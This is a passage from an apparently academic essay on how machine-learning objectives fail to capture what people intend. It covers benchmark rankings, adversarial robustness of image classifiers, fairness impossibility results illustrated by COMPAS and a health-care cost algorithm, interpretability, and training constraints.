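A ranking can't replace a measurement for every purpose, though. A hospital or software company deciding whether a model is good enough to use needs to know how well it will perform on their data, not just whether it beats last year's model. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for a leading reading benchmark. They found no sign that models had been fitted to the old test when they used new questions from Wikipedia, the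 original source. On Amazon reviews, the models' scores fell by an average of 17.4 points, while people did about as well as before.

Rankings also depend on the metric, as the scores of Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon show, so a ranking that holds up on new images may still change when a different kind of mistake is counted. In METR's study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers judged GPT-5's code substantially lower in quality.

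The ImageNet evidence comes from models trained on the same data. Language model developers choose their own data, and some include far more practice on benchmark-like questions than others. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that this can make one family of models look better than another when they differ only in preparation, and proposes giving every model the same practice before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and rankings that had often conflicted became much more consistent. The result supports Hardt's view that benchmarks can produce stable rankings, but only after someone has noticed that a fair comparison requires equal preparation and has made that part of the test. The modified test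 also measures how well a model could perform after further training, not how well it performs as released, and most people who use a model never train it.

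## Case history: adversarial robustness

Hullman and colleagues give adversarial robustness as an example of a stated expectation that led to innovation. They write that noticing image classifiers were "brittle" led to "major improvements to generalization from new approaches to adversarial robustness". It is a good test case because the expectation is simple and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to meet it.

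The work began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. They found such a change for every picture and every network they tried, and people could hardly see the difference. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". They called these inputs *adversarial examples*.

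Szegedy and colleagues also stated the violated expectation: "We expect such network to be robust to small perturbations of its input". They reasoned that a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another. This had seemed too obvious to include in the objective or the test. Testing with random noise would not have exposed the problem either. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Changes chosen by their search were about a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero.

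Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled other networks more often than random noise did, even when those networks were trained on different pictures. The weaknesses of trained image classifiers therefore can't come only from the random seed, unlike those of D'Amour and colleagues' random-feature networks.

### From an expectation to an objective

To formalise the expectation, researchers first had to define a small change. The usual definition sets a limit, ε, on how far any single input value may move. The set of allowed changes is then

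S = { δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i }.

Image files usually record brightness in steps of 1/255. The standard limit on changes to the small images in CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so an attacker may change each value by up to eight steps.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of how such changes could do so much harm. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.1. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the total, but they all push in the same direction:

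1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0.

A picture that scored −0.8, safely "not a cat", now scores 0.2. If the attacker had raised and lowered the inputs at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03. This is why random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture has 150,528 values. With weights of the same size, an attacker could shift the total by 1.0 if they moved each value about a sixth of the smallest step the file can record.

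Deep networks are not linear, however, and the example explains them only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea directly and reported that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the expectation into a training objective:

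minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and S the set of allowed changes to a picture. The inner part finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each picture, and the outer part looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst losses low. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only "no change".

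*Adversarial training* follows almost directly from the formula. For each training picture, the procedure starts from a random point within the limit and moves every pixel value a little in whichever direction increases the loss. It repeats this several times, pulling back any value that has moved by more than ε, and then trains the network on the altered picture with the original label. Against their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier was more than 89% accurate and their CIFAR-10 classifier was 46% accurate. The networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary classification requires.

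Nobody can check every allowed change to a deep network's input, so its measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit, which a stronger attack may lower. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported. Partly for this reason, *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard that stress-tests every model with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack.

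A *certified defence* replaces the search for attacks with a proof. In the linear example, no allowed change can move the total by more than 1.0, so any picture that scores above 1.0 or below −1.0 is safe from every attack within the limit. Researchers can compute similar but usually looser bounds for some deep networks.

### Patterns that people do not use

Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as flaws in the networks or accidents of limited data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that the examples arise because networks respond to patterns that do predict the label but that people don't notice.

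Their definitions treat a feature f as a number computed from the picture, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is above zero. It is *robust* if it still agrees after the worst allowed change, so that

E [ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ]

is also above zero. Training for accuracy favours useful features whether or not they are robust. To a classifier, ears and a tail are no more natural as evidence than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

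They tested the idea by mislabelling a dataset. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. A person looking at the new training set would see only wrong labels. If the alterations carried no information about real cats, the new network should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

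| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, a little information about the new label might get into features that people can see, and Gabriel Goh showed in a reply that this accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. It can't explain the accuracy under a fixed rule, such as "every dog becomes a cat", because the visible shapes then point to the wrong answer. A network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get every dog in the test wrong. The network still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the alterations.

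Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because people decide which pictures count as similar. On this account, the network solved the stated learning problem, but the problem left out a requirement that only people have. The case resembles that of the skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, except that people cannot see the features this network relied on.

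Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not fool other networks. A new network trained on them could not learn to classify real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that useful, non-robust features are enough to cause adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the distinction and calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

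Other replies question how alien the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers computed alterations to the same picture that would fool each of several networks, then averaged them. Much of the apparent noise cancelled out, and in one case a frog-like shape emerged. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the word "useful", arguing that a real feature should help a network learn good general representations as well as labels.

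The mislabelling experiment is strong evidence that the alterations contain information about the labels. It doesn't establish that people and networks rely on entirely different evidence, and the whiskers and the frog suggest some overlap. Adversarial training doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because its objective penalises any change of answer caused by an alteration within the limit, whether the network changed its answer because of a bug or a predictive feature.

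### Where ε and perception disagree

People originally expected the answer to stay the same under changes they would consider unimportant. The formula replaced "unimportant" with "no larger than ε". Mądry and colleagues chose this limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and called better definitions an important subject for future work.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes within the limit that matter to people. They took a handwritten digit, found the most similar example of a different digit, and altered the first to look more like the second. They then asked people to label the result and counted the change as successful if at least about 70% agreed on a new label. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.4, their automated method changed people's answer for 37% of the digits,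 and alterations made by a person did so for 88%.

They tested these digits on a model with a certified defence. For 87% of the ordinary test digits, a proof guaranteed that no change within 0.4 would alter the model's correct answer. The model agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is about chance. The proof was sound, but the changes it covered included some that turn a 3 into a 5, and it guaranteed that the model would still answer 3.

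An ε of 0.4 is far larger than the 8/255, or about 0.03, that researchers use for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem at this smaller limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked the most robust CIFAR-10 model they had trained, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including those it already got wrong without an attack. Three people labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 pictures, and then the originals. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

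People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four people who saw it labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse.

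If we assume that people would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, compared with 73.71% for the model. Without the invalid pictures, the figures are 96.46% and 79.49%. The official score therefore includes cases that people can't get right, but removing them barely changes the gap between people and the model, which stays at about 17 percentage points.

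The study tested only three people, all members of the research team. The attack was aimed at the model, so nobody knows how people would score against an attack that searched for human weaknesses. The result also applies specifically to attacks on robust models. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with changes that look like faint static, but a network trained to ignore static may force the attacker to draw something closer to another object. Earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do.

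Many harmless changes, however, far exceed the limit. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel. People would hardly notice, but at a sharp edge between black and white a pixel's value can change by 255 steps, when the limit allows eight. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews earlier work in which small shifts and rotations fooled leading models, and changing only hue and saturation brought some networks below 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

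Changing ε can't solve both problems, because a smaller value leaves out more harmless changes and a larger one includes more changes that alter the object. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed two pictures of the same kind of object closer together than pictures of different kinds, anyone with one labelled example of each kind could classify any new picture by finding the nearest example. This makes precise Geirhos and colleagues' claim that the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, since in this case a complete statement of the expectation would already be a perfect classifier.

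### Attackers who do not need to be subtle

Researchers often justified the formula by appealing to security, a justification that Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, strongly criticize. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally may crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and will accept visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

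They propose starting from the attacker's situation instead. An attacker may have to preserve the content of a particular picture, avoid arousing suspicion, or deliver working malware, or may face no constraint at all. Each situation implies its own set S. The worst-case objective can in principle use any of these sets, but most are much harder to write down than a limit on pixel values.

This criticism addresses claims about security. Even if no attacker would bother to use invisible changes, they still matter to someone who wants a classifier to recognise objects as people do.

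### Progress and its price

Researchers have made real progress by the measure they wrote down. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 46% in 2017 to 73.71% in 2024, although the two figures come from different attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues reached the higher figure by training on about 500 million images, most of them synthetic. They predicted that with larger networks and more data, accuracy would level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

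Robust models also make more mistakes than ordinary models on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares models from the robustness leaderboards with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the usual limit, the robust models scored between 82% and 94% on unaltered pictures, while an ordinary reference model scored 99.44%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model scored 93.68%, which means it made about eleven times as many mistakes as the reference model. A substantial gap remained when *VanillaBench* compared networks of the same design.

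Ilyas and colleagues' account explains why making a network robust can reduce its accuracy. If some useful features are not robust, a network that ignores them has less evidence to use. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training fails to find it. For such data, stating the expectation of robustness requires no loss of accuracy. In experiments, too, robustness has not always reduced accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on handwritten digits, errors on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. *VanillaBench* found some robust models with little or no loss of accuracy when a small change was defined by a limit on its overall size instead of on the change to each value.

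Hullman and colleagues' phrase "major improvements to generalization" therefore fits accuracy under attack much better than accuracy on ordinary pictures. The evidence for benefits beyond the stated target is mixed. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leaderboard models under several definitions of a small change and found failures that did not appear under the usual definition. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined leading robust ImageNet models and found that their robustness did not guarantee human-aligned categorization.

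Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how far networks remain from human perception. They started from random static and adjusted the pixels until a network gave one category, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. They collected many such pictures and estimated the number of independent ways in which they varied. This was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. If the pictures that a network classifies as cats are spread through almost the whole space of possible pictures, then one of them is probably close to any photograph of a dog, and an attacker needs to change the photograph only slightly to reach it.

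Across 18 networks, those with a lower number tended to be more accurate under attack, but even the most robust were far from the figure for real photographs. This correlation doesn't establish that reducing the number would make a network robust. The results do suggest that adversarial training has moved networks only part of the way towards what people meant.

The problem also affects vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their measurement on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description. Pictures that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The result was much the same when the description was made of random letters.

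Developers can make such models more robust by fine-tuning them on attacked pictures. Fu (2026), in the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, describes this as effective but computationally demanding, and warns that the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack. Some alternatives adjust the model during use, which adds complexity and computation. Others leave the model unchanged and try to clean up the input or the model's internal representation of it.

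## Case history: fairness and interpretability

Researchers in adversarial robustness mostly shared one formula and argued about how well it matched what people meant. Fairness researchers turned one expectation, that a model should treat different groups fairly, into several formulas. Each formula was reasonable, but researchers then proved that in most situations no model can satisfy them all.

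### Two expectations of a risk score

The dispute became public in 2016, when ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

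*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines both expectations. A tool has *error rate balance* if its false positive rate and false negative rate are each the same across groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag. A tool has *predictive parity* if its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is the same across groups.

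Someone could reasonably want either criterion. Without error rate balance, a person who would never reoffend may be more likely to be rated high risk because of their race. A judge also has a reason to treat two defendants with the same rating differently by race if the ratings lack predictive parity.

The trouble comes from an equation that links these rates to the group's *base rate* p, the share of its members who have the outcome:

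FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation is derived only from counts of people, so it holds for any method of prediction. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose half of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome. In each group, 70% of flagged people are true cases, and the tool misses 30% of the true cases. The false positive rate is then 30% in group A and about 13% in group B.

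| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A developer could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. Flagging 210 people by mistake in group B would raise its rate to 30%, but only half of its flagged people would be true cases, compared with 70% in group A. To lower group A's rate to 12.9% and still have 70% of its flagged people be true cases, the tool would have to miss 70% of group A's true cases.

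Chouldechova applied the equation to ProPublica's records, in which 51% of 3,696 Black defendants and 39% of 2,454 white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and COMPAS had predictive parity at the usual thresholds, its error rates had to be unequal. ProPublica and Northpointe had both described the tool correctly.

Many tools give a score instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these. They start from *calibration within groups*, which means that of the people in a group with a score of 20%, 20% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. They also require balance between the groups: people who have the outcome should get the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who don't have it should get the same average score, y. Calibration makes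 a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only other way to meet all the conditions is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a panel of human experts.

### What the proofs do not decide

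Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to handle the conflict. The proofs show that the definitions conflict, but not which one a court or a hospital should use.

Whether false positives or missed cases matter more depends largely on what happens to the people a tool flags. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, people in group A who would not reoffend serve about two months longer on average than such people in group B (12 months × the 0.17 difference in false positive rates), which is a strong reason to care about false positives. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and then a missed case is probably the greater worry.

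Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need the rates to be exactly equal. With the base rates in the COMPAS data, a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both groups would give false positive rates of 31% for Black defendants and 19% for white ones. If the PPVs were instead 72.5% for Black defendants and 67.5% for white ones, and the FNRs 32.5% and 27.5%, the false positive rates would be 26.6% and 22.3%, and no gap would exceed five points. For groups A and B, whose base rates are further apart, the same adjustments would still leave false positive rates of 25.6% and 15.0%.

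Bell and colleagues found many models within such tolerances on five real datasets, and often found more when there were few places to fill. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022), Hsu, Nandy and colleagues adjusted the outputs of trained models and came close to satisfying three incompatible criteria with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) takes results like these as evidence that the impossibility theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs.

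These findings are consistent with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must get closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink to zero. This version allows gaps of a few points, but somebody has to decide that five points is acceptable, and people in the group that does worse may not agree.

Adding more criteria doesn't remove the need for judgement. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can match on everything the list covers and still differ in some other way.

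### Choosing a fairer model among equals

When a pipeline could return many equally good models, a developer might pick the fairest. The choice can determine who is misclassified. In Marx and colleagues' example, four linear rules each had 75% accuracy, but each made all its mistakes on a different quarter of the cases. Bell and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from Rodolfa and colleagues, who found models for four public policy problems that had similar false negative rates across groups, without lowering positive predictive value.

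The word "fairest" hides a difficulty, however. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for yes-or-no outcomes the different kinds of unfairness add up to a fixed total:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (P(A | case) − P(A | not a case)).

The terms on the left measure how far the model departs from Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, weighted by the number of people affected and how well the two groups are mixed among them. P(A | case), on the right, is the share of true cases that belong to group A. The identity assumes that the scores are calibrated for the whole population, but not necessarily within each group.

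In the example of groups A and B, suppose every flagged person gets a score of 70% and everyone else gets 20%, which match the outcome rates for the two groups combined. The mean squared error is then 0.18. Group A has 62.5% of the true cases and 41.7% of the other people, a difference of 0.208, so imbalance and miscalibration total 0.18 × 0.208 = 0.0375. A third of this is imbalance, because people without the outcome get higher scores on average in group A. The rest is miscalibration among the people the tool didn't flag, who all have a score of 20% even though 30% of them have the outcome in group A and only 13% in group B.

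Another model with the same mean squared error would have the same total unfairness, so a developer who chose it to reduce one kind of unfairness would increase another. A more accurate model would have a smaller total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many methods for making models fairer mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

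The choice among equally accurate models still matters, because one kind of unfairness may do far more harm than another in a given use. Violations in opposite directions also cancel in the identity, so one model may have large violations that offset each other while an equally accurate one has only small ones. Most people would prefer the second model, although the totals are identical. But a developer can't defend a choice as "the fairest of the accurate models" without saying which fairness criterion took priority.

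### When cost stands in for illness

All these criteria compare a model's output with the recorded outcome, which may itself be unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to decide wrongly that members of a minority have violated parole. A model could meet the criteria on those records and still preserve the bias.

Software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care had this kind of problem. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace it because they had the software's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the patients' later health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients enrolled at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used patients' insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. Patients with scores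 in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra care programme. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors, who considered them for the programme.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker on average. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

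The discrepancy arises because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce its use. Predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced these differences more faithfully.

To estimate the size of the gap, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which aren't available to a model in advance, so the result isn't an estimate of what a better model would achieve.

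They also tried changing the label, a remedy that a developer could use. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, varying only the label, and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
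|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on total cost and the one trained on chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a developer could have defended either model on that measure. But the proportion of Black patients among those selected was nearly twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions.

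The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to replace the cost label with an index of cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is good evidence for Hullman and colleagues' thesis, because the improvement came from restating the goal and needed no new learning method. The score tracked illness better, but this doesn't show that patients became healthier. A count of diagnosed conditions is still a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

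*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity tests would have approved cost as a reliable measure. That seems right only if the evaluators took the score to measure use of care. If they had asked whether the score measured need, comparing it with patients' health would have revealed the gap, as it did for Obermeyer and colleagues. Such a comparison may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients.

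The comparison has to go beyond averages, though. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost score into a prediction of illness and tested it on synthetic data based on the original records. They detected no error overall, but when they grouped patients by the features that best predict illness, the score underestimated illness in the sickest third and overestimated it in the others. Black patients were overrepresented in the sickest third, so the underestimation affected them more often. There was also a racial gap within that third. Correcting the score for the sickest patients would help with the underestimation but might leave the racial gap.

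Doctors had the final say on many patients, so they could have corrected for the score. In practice, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made this share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

This result complicates a common argument for leaving room for human judgement. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness, points out that discretion is useful when an institution can't fully specify how it wants to decide. In one of its examples, an automated system allocated carers to people with illnesses, and an assessor had to enter whether each person had any foot problems. The assessor answered no for one person because they were an amputee. Someone with authority over the decision would have noticed the absurdity. The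 doctors had that authority, but it is harder to notice that a score is measuring cost than that a form has missed an amputation.

### Explanations for what nobody specified

People often ask for an explanation in these circumstances, hoping to see what a model relies on. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that this demand comes from "incompleteness" in how people have formalised the problem. Nobody asks for an explanation of how a machine sorts letters by postal code, because mistakes matter little and the task is well understood. Mistakes in aircraft collision avoidance matter much more, but people have studied and tested it enough to trust it without explanations.

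"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty from incompleteness in how a problem is specified. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. They can't calculate the effect of a requirement that nobody has thought of. For instance, a system that optimises cholesterol levels may ignore whether patients will keep taking the treatment. An explanation of the system's reasoning gives people a chance to notice the omission.

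Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts an example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. In the records they did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would lose the treatment that had protected them. A held-out test would not reveal this, but a doctor who saw the rule would probably object at once, even if no one had thought to state beforehand that asthma must not count as protection.

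Lipton agrees that people want interpretation when the formal objective differs from what matters in use, but finds that the task of interpretation "appears underspecified". Researchers have wanted interpretable models so that they can trust them, find causes, judge whether the models will work in new conditions, give decision-makers more information, and check for discrimination. Even "trust" is ambiguous. It can mean confidence that a model is accurate, which a good test can establish without an explanation. It can also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case people may also care whether the model fails on cases that a human would get right.

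The methods differ as much as the aims. Some researchers want *transparency*, meaning that a person can follow how the model works. Others accept a *post-hoc explanation*, which gives useful information about a decision without describing the mechanism behind it. People routinely explain their own decisions this way, although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

Lipton also disputes the popular view that linear models are transparent and neural networks are not. No one can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes age and immune deficiency.

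Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, calls the resulting problem "double underspecification". A developer with many equally accurate models narrows the choice by adding a requirement, such as fairness or explainability. But people disagree about what those words mean, so resolving the ambiguity in the learning problem introduces another in the requirement itself. Creager goes too far in presenting this as unavoidable. Epidemiologists can decide which of two forecasts to believe by measuring how long patients stay infectious, without having to define a contested term. The description does fit fairness and interpretability, where the missing information is a decision about what people want.

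*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) proposes turning each group's need for information into its own formal problem instead of looking for a single definition. Karimi and colleagues did this for people who want to change a decision. Their method searches for the smallest set of changes to a person's circumstances that would produce a different result. A rejected loan applicant could use it to decide what to do next, but an auditor couldn't use it to find out whether the lender discriminates.

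A general definition is still missing. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the goal as

minimise over θ: L(f(z; θ), y), such that f is "interpretable" for h,

where f is the model, θ its parameters, z its input, y the correct answer, L the error and h the person who has to understand it. Everything here has a mathematical meaning except the word in quotation marks. The paper proposes a way to formalise it, but describes the conditions that make a model interpretable as an open question, ten years after Lipton made the same complaint.

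Without an agreed definition, researchers also have to decide what would count as a good explanation. The cheapest tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe involve no people. A researcher measures something like the number of features a model uses and treats a low number as a proxy for interpretability, much as cost was a proxy for illness. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most suitable where experiments have already shown that people find such models easier to understand, though they also allow it for early-stage methods or where experiments on people would be unethical. Other tests ask volunteers to predict a model's output from an explanation, or to say what would have to change to produce a different output. Success shows that the volunteers understood the explanation, but not that it would help them do a job. To find that out, researchers have to give explanations to the people who will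 use them, such as doctors making diagnoses, and see whether they catch more errors than they would with explanations written by a colleague.

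## Trials of constraints added to training

An explanation may show a doctor that a model treats asthma as protection against pneumonia, but to repair the model, the developer has to change something in training. The most direct change is to add the doctor's objection as a constraint. If Hullman and colleagues are right that innovations often come from making expectations explicit, models trained this way should be better than models from a well-tuned pipeline without the constraint.

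### A constraint that should cost nothing

Constraints usually make a model less accurate, because they stop it from using some of the evidence. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that this loss can disappear when underspecification is the main problem. If a pipeline could return many models with near-identical held-out scores, a constraint that excludes the unwanted ones still leaves good ones to choose from. They cite work in which researchers reduced BERT's reliance on gender stereotypes with little or no loss of accuracy. The conjecture doesn't cover cases like the skin-lesion network, where using surgical ink improved predictions on the training data.

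D'Amour and colleagues also tried the idea on their model of kidney injury, which had relied partly on the time of day. They retrained one version without the time stamp, and it scored 0.368 on their measure of held-out performance, while the 15 original models had scored between 0.346 and 0.366. Removing the time stamp therefore did not lower held-out performance. But the new model's internal state still predicted the time of day with 85% accuracy, presumably because other entries, such as which blood tests staff had ordered, follow the same daily routine. Deleting an input is thus a weak way to make a model ignore the information it contains. This was a single preliminary run, and they report its held-out score but not its score on the stress tests that had exposed the problem.

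### Four ways to write an expectation into training

A *monotonic constraint* requires the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. For a model f that predicts whether cancer patients will survive, a doctor might require that

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ differs from x only in having a higher cancer stage.

Models built from decision trees can meet this requirement exactly. Training repeatedly splits patients into groups and rejects any split that would give patients at a higher stage a better predicted chance of survival.

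Sometimes an expert knows only that the model should ignore part of the input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a model for responding to inputs that an expert has ruled out. The quantity to minimise is roughly

prediction error + λ Σ (Aᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

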